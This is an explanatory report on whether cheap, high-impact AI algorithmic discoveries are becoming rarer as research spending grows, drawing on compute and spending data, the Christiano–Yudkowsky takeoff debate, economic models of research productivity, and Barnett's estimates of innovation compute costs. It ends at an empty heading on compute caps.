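# Are cheap, high-impact AI discoveries becoming rarer as spending grows?

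## What is a cheap, high-impact AI discovery?

A cheap, high-impact AI discovery is an idea that cost little to find and greatly improved AI systems, either by reducing the computing they need or by providing a new way to make them more capable. Spending on AI research has multiplied since 2023, and the expected effect on the supply of such ideas isn't obvious. More people are looking, with more equipment, but competing researchers may already have found the easy gains.

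Whether cheap, high-impact AI discoveries are becoming rarer depends a good deal on what "cheap" and "rarer" mean. "Cheap" can mean cheap in dollars or cheap relative to the largest training runs, and "rarer" has several meanings that can lead to different conclusions. Two people could agree on every discovery since 2023, including its date and cost, and still disagree about the trend.

### How models learn

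A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. A rule called the optimizer uses the error in each prediction to adjust the weights. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

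A model that has only been pretrained can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on worked examples, human ratings or problems with checkable answers. They can also use test-time compute, which is computation done while the model answers, for example to produce a long chain of reasoning.

Developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, estimates that OpenAI used 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 (2020) and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (March 2023), and that Google used 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra (December 2023). The largest runs grew four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024.

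### What makes a discovery high-impact

The usual measure of an improvement's impact is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement without using it. If a new method reaches a certain loss with 10²⁴ FLOP and the old method needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the compute-equivalent gain is 3. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, as improvements in methods or data accumulate. By most estimates, that compute falls several-fold a year.

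An idea can bring a different gain in small models than in large ones. Epoch AI discusses experiments from the paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that compare the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM was 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the fitted lines to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000, but that figure could easily be badly off, because the largest experiment used only about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM runs stayed under 10¹⁷. Still, the direction is clear enough to call the Transformer a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain grows as training runs get larger.

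"High-impact" has to refer to an idea's effect at the scale of leading models. This report counts an idea as high-impact if it gives a gain of about 1.5 times at that scale, meaning that a developer without it would need about 50% more training compute to get the same result. An idea also qualifies if it opens a new way to gain capability, since a ratio of training compute may not capture that kind of benefit. Test-time compute is the obvious candidate.

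Some measured gains overstate how much a discovery improves efficiency. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. This apparent gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute needed to train BERT first. Gains from post-training are hard to track because pretraining loss does not measure them, and developers publish too little about the compute post-training uses for anyone to fit a reliable trend.

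A 1.5-fold gain is also a fairly low bar. If the compute used in leading training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, that growth delivers the same improvement in about three months and a twentyfold improvement in about two years. The size of a gain matters for whether AI progress is continuous, meaning that a system only slightly less capable comes before each more capable one. Discoveries near 1.5-fold fit easily into continuous progress, even if they are frequent, but a very large one that works immediately at full scale might not.

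### Finding, proving and exploiting

An idea incurs at least three separate costs, and people often quote one as if it were another.

Finding the idea means getting to the first convincing demonstration, which can take a handful of small training runs and some months of a few people's time. The working threshold for "cheap" is about $1 million, adjusted for inflation, covering compute and labour together. At a laboratory that pays its researchers $1 million a year, two people's pay alone would reach that threshold in six months.

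Proving the idea at scale means showing that it still works in a model worth releasing. Many tricks that help small models stop helping as models get larger. OpenAI describes a sequence in which researchers write code and run experiments, test the improvements at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest.

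Exploiting the idea means training the product and serving it to customers. These costs make headlines, but they have little to do with the cost of finding the idea.

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes the final run, which produces the released model, as the last step in a long process of exploration. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. Neither figure shows what a discovery cost, because the $500 million went to exploitation and the remaining $4.5 billion covered both finding discoveries and proving them, in proportions that outsiders can't see.

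If OpenAI had lacked one idea with a gain of 1.5, it would have had to spend $750 million instead of $500 million on its final runs to get the same results. If that idea cost $1 million to find, it would have saved 250 times that amount in one year, before subtracting the cost of proving it.

Replication and failed attempts both complicate estimates of what a discovery cost. A rival who knows what works can reproduce a result for a fraction of the original outlay, as Epoch AI points out, so a cheap replication is poor evidence that the original was cheap. Failed attempts add to the cost of finding an idea that works. If a laboratory tries fifty ideas at $200,000 each and one succeeds, that idea cost $200,000 and counts as a cheap discovery, but the laboratory paid $10 million to find it. Both figures are correct, but a history of successful ideas will tend to include only the $200,000.

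### Cheap in dollars, or cheap next to the largest run?

A researcher at a large company may well call an experiment cheap if it takes 1% of the compute of the company's next model. This definition is sensible for budgeting research but bad for measuring a trend, because the amount that counts as cheap rises as the leading training runs get more expensive.

In an invented example, the leading training run costs $10 million in an early year and $500 million in a later one, so the relative line, set at 1% of that cost, rises from $100,000 to $5 million. Each year brings five important discoveries, which cost $200,000 to $900,000 each in the early year and $2 million to $4 million each in the later one. The number of cheap discoveries falls from five to none by the fixed $1 million line but rises from none to five by the relative line.

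If "cheap" means using no more than 1% of the compute of a leading training run, the threshold changes as those runs do. Epoch AI estimates that 1% of GPT-3's training compute was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, while 1% of Gemini Ultra's was 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than all the compute used to train GPT-3. By the end of 2023, someone could have repeated the largest training run of early 2020 and called it a cheap experiment. The threshold can also fall. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had historically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT, but it trained GPT-5 with less than it had used for GPT-4.5. It would be odd to say that discoveries became more expensive because OpenAI used less compute to train its newer model.

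A fixed dollar limit becomes looser over time, because a dollar buys more computation every year. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour (round numbers for Nvidia's H100), a million dollars buys about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the computation used to train GPT-3. The same budget therefore allows far more ambitious experiments than it did in 2020, which should make cheap discoveries easier. If they became rarer anyway, that would be stronger evidence that ideas are running out than the count alone suggests.

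The fixed line also fits the practical question better. A university group, a start-up or an automated researcher (an AI agent that proposes, runs and judges AI experiments with little human help) can discover only what its own budget allows, however large other people's training runs are.

### Three ways to become rarer

Suppose researchers make 4 cheap, high-impact discoveries in a year when the field spends $5 billion on research, and 6 in a year some time later, when it spends $50 billion.

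Finds per year rose by half, but finds per billion dollars fell 85%, from 0.8 to 0.12. It is therefore correct to say that cheap discoveries keep coming, if they are counted per year, and also that they are becoming rarer, if they are counted per dollar.

Another measure is the cheap finds' share of total progress, which can stay the same in this example. Gains multiply, so the shares are calculated with logarithms. If each find has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5, the 4 early finds together give 1.5⁴, or about 5. If all algorithmic progress that year came to a factor of 10, the cheap finds account for log 5 / log 10, or about 70%. The 6 later finds together give 1.5⁶, or about 11.4. If total progress in the later year was a factor of 30, their share is log 11.4 / log 30, which is also about 70%.

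The right way to measure how often cheap, high-impact discoveries occur depends on the question. The number per year helps show how fast AI is improving. The number per dollar or per researcher helps show whether research is getting harder. Whether it is getting harder is a large part of the debate over a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving its own methods while computing hardware stays roughly fixed. The share of progress that comes from cheap discoveries shows how much would remain if everyone stopped making expensive ones.

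### How fast spending has grown

The capital expenditures of the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, are the best-documented figures but the least relevant. The investment firm Vanguard's chart *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that they dipped slightly in 2023 and then climbed steeply, to $777 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure must be partly a forecast, as the year is not over.

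Companies define capital spending differently, so Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* used the financial filings of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to count cash purchases plus new finance leases. By this measure, the five companies spent nearly $500 billion in 2025. Their spending had grown 70% a year since GPT-4's release and would reach $770 billion in 2026 if the trend held. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put expected 2026 spending lower, at nearly $700 billion. A four- to fivefold rise since 2023 seems a safe estimate.

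Very little of this capital spending goes to research. Some of it pays for data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems, according to Axios. Most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers, according to Epoch AI. Capital spending measures how much capacity the industry is building, and most of that capacity will serve customers or run other companies' software.

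The laboratories' own compute bills come closer. Anthropic's are the best known, because the company filed to sell shares in 2026. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts its compute and infrastructure spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026) reports $7.33 billion for 2025, about triple the year before. Spending in the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). OpenAI's compute spending started from a higher base but has grown more slowly, about threefold a year by Josh You's figures. The company has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to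 Epoch AI.

These bills still combine research with serving customers. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for running models for users. The estimate relied on press reports of the company's projections, but its total of $6.8 billion is reasonably close to the $7.33 billion that Anthropic later disclosed in its public filing.

| Year | Hyperscaler capital spending (Vanguard) | Anthropic: research and customers together | Research compute only (Epoch AI) |
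|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | – | – |
| 2023 | $154 billion | $0.43 billion | – |
| 2024 | $241 billion | about $2.4 billion | OpenAI: about $5 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $7.33 billion | Anthropic: about $4.1 billion |
| 2026 | $777 billion, partly forecast | about $19 billion in nine months | – |

Measuring discoveries per research dollar requires the figures in the right-hand column, which has only two entries, from different companies. Any claim about the trend since 2022 therefore assumes that research has kept a roughly steady share of the total. That may be wrong, since revenue has grown very fast and customers use compute too. Better data may be coming. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how it allocates its compute, and gives a first snapshot.

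Figures for research staff are less reliable. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) gives revenue of $6.6 million per employee. Anthropic took in roughly $19.7 billion in the twelve months to June 2026, which would imply about 3,000 employees, or considerably more if the calculation includes the summer's revenue. Yet Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists about $14 million per employee for Anthropic in May, and $6.5 million for OpenAI. All of these figures count salespeople and lawyers along with researchers. Headcount estimates suggest that total staff has grown about 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold at Anthropic. If research staff grew at a similar pace, compute per researcher has gone up at both companies.

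Finds per dollar can fall even if good ideas are as plentiful as ever, because finding better methods takes both labour and experimental compute, and each is of limited use without the other. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With ten times the compute and three times the labour, progress speeds up about 5.2-fold. If discoveries keep pace with progress, finds per unit of compute drop by almost half, while finds per researcher rise by about 70%. This drop occurs even though the formula has no term for ideas getting harder to find, so we should expect some decline per dollar whenever compute grows faster than the staff who use it.

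## Why might spending make cheap discoveries rarer?

If an idea costs $1 million to find and saves a company $250 million, many companies should be looking for ideas like it, and the more they spend looking, the fewer should be left. Economists similarly argue that underpriced shares are hard to find because other traders have usually bought them already.

### The efficient-market argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, applied this reasoning to AI in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay about how abruptly very powerful AI will arrive. Suppose a group can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, raising half as much to train a weaker system would almost certainly have been worthwhile, because even that system would have earned enormous profits. If investors take such opportunities, every very powerful system will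 follow one that was nearly as good.

Christiano extended the argument to research ideas in a written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects much more abrupt AI progress than he does (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that starts working only after somebody tells its builders about batch normalization, a trick that stabilises training. Christiano thought this would happen all the time to individual projects but not to the leading ones, whose researchers have already found the easy improvements. He said he would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost, though a tenfold return wouldn't surprise him if someone had picked out that case because it worked.

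By this standard, a $1 million idea that saves $250 million should be very unusual. It looks less unusual if the cost includes failed attempts. If fifty attempts cost $10 million in total and one succeeds, the return is 25 to 1.

Larger training budgets also change which ideas are worth trying. When a company spends $10 million on its final training runs, an idea with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5 saves it $5 million, so a $200,000 attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 4%. When the company spends $500 million, the idea saves $250 million, and the same attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.08%. A company that follows these incentives will try ideas that are up to fifty times less likely to work, so it will make fewer discoveries per dollar.

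The argument is less useful for predicting the number of cheap discoveries per year. In an efficient market, someone would find each cheap idea soon after it became findable, so the yearly count would depend on how often new ones became findable, which could be often or hardly ever.

A week later, in a second debate, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky described their disagreement as one between "innovation" and "industry". Christiano thought a new technology starts out small and erratic, then becomes more predictable as more people work on it and care about it, and big jumps become much rarer. He thought deep learning was already well into this change, and that new ideas increasingly helped no more than a modest increase in model size would.

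In one of his examples, Christiano guessed that a carefully tuned LSTM would need only about three times the compute of a Transformer, which Yudkowsky doubted. Later experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found a 26-fold gap, even in very small models. It seems likely that Christiano underestimated how much a single idea, the Transformer, had contributed, though perhaps nobody has tuned an LSTM as carefully as he had in mind.

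### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's main objection was that a field can attract a lot of money and still leave its best opportunities almost untouched. The Wright brothers' budget was tiny compared with what the world spent on developing vehicles. Many companies were spending billions on better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. But no other team of about fifteen people with access to a large company's chips was attempting the same thing. He wrote that advances very often come where "investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap".

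According to Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky thought *Takeoff speeds* assumed a world without secrets. He borrowed the term from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses it for things that are knowable but not yet widely known. In a world without secrets, nobody could spend $1 billion on the crucial approach before someone else had spent $100 million on it.

Yudkowsky also doubted that markets are efficient enough for the argument, even under the best conditions. In September 2021, shares connected with the Chinese property developer Evergrande were falling sharply, several weeks after he had read about the company's troubles. Stock markets have far more participants than AI research and are much easier to enter. If they can react late, he argued in the debate by Christiano and colleagues, there is little reason to expect AI investors to be early. Christiano pointed out that the market as a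 whole had fallen only 1.5% since the Friday before. That seems fair, but Yudkowsky's point was about the larger swings in shares connected with Evergrande.

A stronger objection to the efficient-market argument is that investors can compete for an opportunity only if they can recognise it. Yudkowsky said he would not have recognised the Transformer as important from a description before anyone had tried it, and Christiano agreed that no actual person could have. If researchers can't tell a good idea from a bad one without testing it, even a very competitive field will miss some good ones.

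AlphaGo is an example of how two people can read the same facts differently. Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Christiano calculated that AlphaGo's successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, or sixteen years of progress at the earlier rate in about five years. He attributed some of the gap to more powerful hardware during play and to flaws in the ratings, and estimated that progress was roughly ten years ahead of schedule.

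Christiano argued that very little money had gone into Go, so a large laboratory could easily leap ahead of programs written by one or two people. Yudkowsky argued that the leap happened in the middle of a huge software industry. Both are right, because they define the field differently. Language-model research as a whole is very crowded today, but only a handful of people may be working on a particular question within it.

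### Have events since 2021 favoured either side?

Christiano's forecast about spending has done well. In 2021 he guessed the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and expected that to grow enormously. Yudkowsky said if spending on a single project passed $50 billion, observers should start to lean slightly towards Christiano's view. OpenAI has committed about that much to compute for 2026, although it will use that compute to serve customers as well as for research.

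Fast growth also weakens Christiano's argument. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the field went from $100 billion of research in its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year. Researchers would not have had time to find the ideas that the new money made worth finding. Spending has not grown that fast. Even hyperscaler capital spending, most of which isn't research, less than doubled in 2026.

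Yudkowsky and Christiano also forecast whether AI would be capable of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance. Christiano initially put it below 4% and later raised his estimate to 8%. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

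This favors Yudkowsky only slightly, because if one forecaster gives an event 16% and the other 8%, its occurrence should shift the odds between them by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were partly luck, since the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do and the sixth was far beyond any system. Automated theorem proving also had little funding in 2021, and Christiano thought it had many easy improvements left to find.

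### The lesson of Moore's Law

The best-known evidence that research gets harder as a field matures comes from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), compares the growth of research effort with the growth of its results. One example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the 2010s, keeping up this doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, with the number of researchers estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. For the US economy as a whole, the paper calculates that research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth in income per person constant.

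Their method treats each doubling as the same amount of progress, although in absolute terms a researcher today adds far more transistors to a chip than one in 1971 did. Proportional growth seems the right measure for AI, because compute-equivalent gains multiply.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows how many researchers chipmakers needed to keep up the two-year doubling. The industry planned its research around that pace and grew rich enough to hire many more people. If it had hired half as many, the doubling might have taken three years, or only two years and a month. Rival chipmakers also had to solve many of the same problems separately. If this duplication meant that research output grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, 18 times the people would have done only 4.2 times the useful work, and chips would have become 4.2 times harder to improve, not 18 times.

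The economy-wide result is even more doubtful, because productivity depends on more than ideas. In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025) followed the patents of US firms over several decades. They found that patents per researcher rose and that the link between patents and growth stayed fairly stable. They attribute the slowdown to changes in growth unrelated to patenting. This shows that slow growth alone is weak evidence that ideas are running out, but it doesn't refute Bloom and his co-authors, because firms can file more patents without inventing more.

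Even at face value, the chip figures are not very alarming for AI. Chips went through about 21 doublings while research effort grew 18-fold, so each doubling took about 15% more effort than the last. If AI methods got harder to improve at that rate, a developer would need about 24% more research effort each year to keep tripling its algorithmic efficiency annually. Leading developers have been increasing their compute spending much faster than that.

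The chip figures also measure the research effort of a whole industry, which can rise for two reasons. Each successful idea may cost more to find, or each may be as cheap as ever but come after more failures. Individual discoveries become more expensive only in the first case. Two simple models help distinguish these cases.

### A pool that empties

Suppose there are 20 undiscovered cheap, high-impact ideas, and no new ones appear. Researchers search at random and find each remaining idea at a rate of 0.1 per unit of effort. After a total effort of E, the chance that a given idea is still undiscovered is e^(−0.1E), and the expected number found is 20 × (1 − e^(−0.1E)).

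We now assume that cumulative effort triples every year. We also add 200 ideas that take a hundred times as much effort to find, to see what happens to the rest of progress.

| Year | Cumulative effort | New cheap finds | Cheap finds per unit of effort | New costly finds | Cheap share of finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.90 | 0.2 | 90% |
| 2 | 3 | 3.3 | 1.64 | 0.4 | 89% |
| 3 | 9 | 6.7 | 1.11 | 1.2 | 85% |
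| 4 | 27 | 6.8 | 0.38 | 3.5 | 66% |
| 5 | 81 | 1.3 | 0.02 | 10.2 | 12% |

The number of cheap finds rises for four years and then collapses. It peaks just before the pool runs out, when effort is higher than in any earlier year and there are still cheap finds left to make. Finds per unit of effort fall from the start, so they are an earlier sign that the pool is running out.

The total number of discoveries keeps rising throughout, from 10.3 in the fourth year to 11.6 in the fifth. A university group or start-up that could afford only cheap ideas would notice that they had gone, but someone who looked only at overall progress would not.

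Growing budgets use up the cheap ideas quickly. At a steady one unit of effort a year, finding 90% of them would take 23 years, but if cumulative effort tripled annually, that point would come during the fourth year. If there were 200 cheap ideas instead of 20, each year would bring ten times as many finds, but annual finds would still peak in the same year. If each idea were ten times harder to find, the peak would come only about two years later.

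### Draws that keep setting records

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), the economist Samuel Kortum wanted to explain why the number of patents had stayed roughly flat while the number of researchers grew. His model has no fixed stock of ideas. In a simple version, each attempt is a random draw from the same distribution of quality, and a draw is useful only if it beats every earlier one.

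The chance that draw number n sets a record is 1/n, since each of the n draws so far is equally likely to be the best. Adding up these chances from the 1,001st draw to the 3,000th gives about ln 3, or 1.1 expected records, and the next 6,000 draws add another 1.1. As long as cumulative draws triple every year, we should expect about 1.1 records a year, while records per draw fall by two-thirds each year.

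If each attempt costs $200,000, the field spends $400 million in the first of those years and $1.2 billion in the second. The cost per record rises from about $360 million to $1.1 billion only because there are more failed attempts for each record. Each winning attempt still costs $200,000, so every discovery remains cheap by the $1 million threshold.

The steady flow of records continues only if spending keeps multiplying. If cumulative draws grew by only half each year, there would be about 0.4 records a year. If the number of draws per year stayed constant, there would be only about 0.1 records in the tenth year.

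To count as high-impact, a record must also beat the previous best by a factor of at least 1.5. How often this happens depends on how common exceptional ideas are. If the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2.5, extremely good ideas are rare but not vanishingly so. A typical record then improves on the previous best by a factor of about 1.5, and about 36% of records are high-impact. This gives 0.4 high-impact discoveries a year for as long as the growth lasts.

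With an exponential distribution, in which exceptional draws are much rarer, the average record beats the previous best by about 13% after a thousand draws and 7% after a million. Records still arrive just as often, but almost none count as high-impact. The shape of the distribution therefore matters at least as much as the number of records, and that shape is hard to infer from the few ideas that have succeeded so far.

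Which model suits AI better depends partly on whether new ideas replace old ones or can be combined with them. A developer normally trains a given set of weights with one optimizer, so a new optimizer has to beat the old one, much as in the record model. A better way of filtering training data can be added to almost any other improvement, which is closer to drawing another idea from a pool.

### Why the pool may refill, or stay unpicked

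An idea that fails with one generation of AI models may work with the next, even if nobody has improved the idea. For example, a developer might train a model by letting it try each problem 64 times and rewarding correct answers. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, there is less than a 1% chance of any correct answer to reward, but if it solves the problem once in ten attempts, it will almost certainly produce one.

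Model size alone can have a similar effect. In the discussion by Christiano and colleagues, Christiano said the easy improvements include new ones that matter more as models grow. His example was normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a workable range. Neglecting it causes severe problems that appear only in large models, so fixing them becomes worthwhile only when someone builds one.

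Scale-dependent innovations can also become high-impact long after researchers first try them. Suppose an idea has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1 today, and the gain grows by 11% with every tenfold increase in training compute. After a thousandfold increase, the gain reaches 1.5. Training compute has historically grown four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes between four and five years.

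Falling hardware prices also increase the number of ideas that can be demonstrated cheaply. A demonstration that costs $3 million today, nearly all of it for compute, will count as cheap once compute costs a quarter as much.

If such changes added two new cheap ideas to the pool each year, researchers would still make about two cheap discoveries a year after the original 20 ran out, because well-funded researchers would find new ideas almost as soon as they appeared. This is the efficient market that Christiano describes.

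Ideas may also remain because laboratories all pursue the approach that worked most recently. Suppose 95% of effort goes to the fashionable half of the 20 ideas. After 81 units of effort, researchers have found all ten fashionable ideas, but more than four of the ten neglected ones remain. In the fifth year, the neglected half gets 5% of the effort but produces nearly all the finds, about 3.2. This is an example of Yudkowsky's thin investment, and a small group willing to work on unfashionable ideas would do very well.

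Laboratories have decent reasons to work on the same methods as their rivals. They take a serious commercial risk if they fall behind on a method that rivals have already proved, and they probably lose nothing by ignoring an untested one. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much effort this diverts from untested methods.

Secrecy also wastes effort by leading laboratories to repeat each other's discoveries. If five equal laboratories search the same pool of ideas without sharing results, after 27 units of effort they have found 18.7 different ideas between them, but each knows only about 8.3. More than half of their finds are repeats. Several companies may also use a cheap discovery for a year before an outsider publishes it, so a count based on publications will record it late.

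Duplication lowers the number of discoveries per dollar, but it makes that number fall over time only if the share of attempts that are repeats grows, for example because laboratories publish less than they used to. If four-fifths of all attempts have always been repeats, duplication lowers discoveries per dollar by the same proportion every year, so it doesn't change the trend.

### What the models predict

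The table assumes that research spending keeps multiplying.

| Model | Cheap, high-impact finds per year | Finds per research dollar | Share of progress from cheap finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool | Rise, then collapse | Fall from the start, and fastest at the end | High at first, then close to zero |
| Record draws, exceptional ideas fairly common | Steady | Fall as fast as spending grows | Steady, unless costly ideas speed up |
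| Record draws, exceptional ideas very rare | Dwindle, although small records continue | Fall faster than spending grows | Falls |
| Pool that refills at a steady rate | Settle at the rate of refilling | Fall as spending grows | Steady or falling, depending on costly ideas |

Finds per dollar fall in every row, so we can't use such a fall to tell which model is right. The yearly count is more informative, but it can mislead badly near a peak. In the fixed pool, the fourth year produces 6.8 cheap discoveries, the most in any year so far, but only 1.3 are left to find after that.

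## Have innovations become costlier to find?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the best data on how much compute AI discoveries require. It estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations. Among those that needed a significant amount, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year. But most of the innovations needed so little compute at first that this growth may still leave room for researchers with small budgets.

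### How Barnett estimated the costs

Barnett started from two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Both were among the best open models when they came out, and their developers had described the training in detail. He also went through three earlier models that they built on. He listed only innovations that were used in at least one of these five models, or that inspired something that was. The innovations date from 2014 to December 2024 and include the Transformer, filters for training data and ways of splitting a training run across thousands of chips.

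For each innovation, Barnett calculated the total FLOP used to train all the models in the original paper. The total includes ablations, which are runs that remove or change one part of a method to see how much it matters. He also recorded the hardware capacity, meaning how many operations per second the researchers' chips could perform at their peak.

Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of floating-point operations (FLOP). Most of these do the same mathematics faster or across more chips, so researchers don't need to train a whole model to check that it still learns. Among the other 27, the FLOP used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year, but the data for that trend effectively end in 2023 because Barnett lists no hardware figure for any innovation from 2024.

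The table below groups Barnett's entries by year and counts those that used less than 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-2 (2019). The dollar column uses rental prices from 2024 and 2025.

| Year | Innovations | Under 10²¹ FLOP | Median FLOP, leaving out negligible entries | Median at recent prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | 15 | 12 (80%) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | $260 |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 (43%) | 5.5 × 10²¹ | $12,000 |
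| 2023 | 6 | 3 (50%) | 6.0 × 10²¹ | $13,000 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 | 1.2 × 10²³ | $270,000 |

Up to early 2021, seven of the eight new architectures, data methods and training methods stayed under 10²¹ FLOP, but none of the ten since then has. The only later entries under that threshold are engineering improvements, such as FlashAttention, which computes one of the Transformer's main operations with far less memory traffic.

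### What the innovations cost in dollars

A limit of 10²¹ FLOP is much stricter than a limit of $1 million, since 10²¹ FLOP costs about $2,200 on an Nvidia H800 chip that runs at 25% of its peak speed and costs $2 an hour. These values fall within the ranges that Denain and Wu (2026) use to convert FLOP to dollars in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They assume that the chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of it, and that an hour costs $1.50 to $3.

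The Transformer paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would cost about $90 at this rate. It cost more in 2017, when the researchers used one machine with eight much slower chips. Running at a quarter of its peak speed, that machine would have needed about 520 hours, or 4,200 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the total would have been about $8,400.

Tensor parallelism (2019), which splits individual calculations in a network across several chips, used 7 × 10²² FLOP. That would cost about $160,000 at recent prices. But Barnett's hardware figure corresponds to 512 of Nvidia's V100 chips, for which the same assumptions give a cost of about $1.2 million, so tensor parallelism may have exceeded the $1 million threshold when it was new.

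The most compute-intensive entry is multi-token prediction (2024), which trains a model to predict several pieces of text at once. It took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 430,000 chip-hours, at an estimated cost of $870,000. Under Denain and Wu's least favourable assumptions, the estimate is $2.2 million.

Nearly all of these innovations, including those from 2024, were cheap if we count only the compute used in the published experiments. For one 2024 innovation, a method for spreading work evenly among the sub-networks of DeepSeek's models, that compute cost about $6,200.

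Barnett did not estimate labour costs, which must have been most of the cost of the early ideas. The Transformer paper has eight authors. If each spent three months on it and cost Google $400,000 a year, their time came to $800,000, about a hundred times as much as the compute. When compute costs a few thousand dollars, it can double several times without changing the total much. By 2024 it often cost a few hundred thousand dollars, so further doublings would noticeably raise the total.

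Barnett expects that, if the trend continues, the median innovation that uses non-negligible compute will need 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. That would cost $2.2 million at recent prices, or about $700,000 if performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, the rate since 2023 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. With salaries included, a typical discovery of this kind would be at or near the $1 million threshold in either case.

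### More expensive, but a smaller share of the largest runs

Cheaper hardware offsets part of the growth in FLOP. Barnett assumes that performance per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, so the dollar cost of an innovation's experiments roughly doubles annually. If hardware improves at Epoch AI's faster rate, the cost rises by about 70% a year.

Leading training runs have grown much faster. Epoch AI estimates that their compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and their cost 3.5-fold a year. Suppose a demonstration costs $100,000 when the largest training run costs $50 million. If the demonstration's cost doubles every year and the largest run's grows 3.5-fold, after three years they cost $800,000 and $2.1 billion. The demonstration is then eight times as expensive, but its cost has fallen from 0.2% to 0.04% of the largest run's.

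A leading laboratory would barely notice this increase, but a university group might have to stop this kind of research. Discoveries are therefore getting more expensive by the fixed-dollar definition but cheaper by the relative one.

The relative decline is less certain for recent years. The median in Barnett's list rose 22-fold between 2022 and 2024, while fivefold annual growth would have made the largest runs 25 times bigger, leaving the ratio almost unchanged. But the list has only five entries with non-negligible compute in 2022 and eight in 2024, so one or two different choices could easily have moved the medians a lot.

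### Would compute caps have prevented these discoveries?

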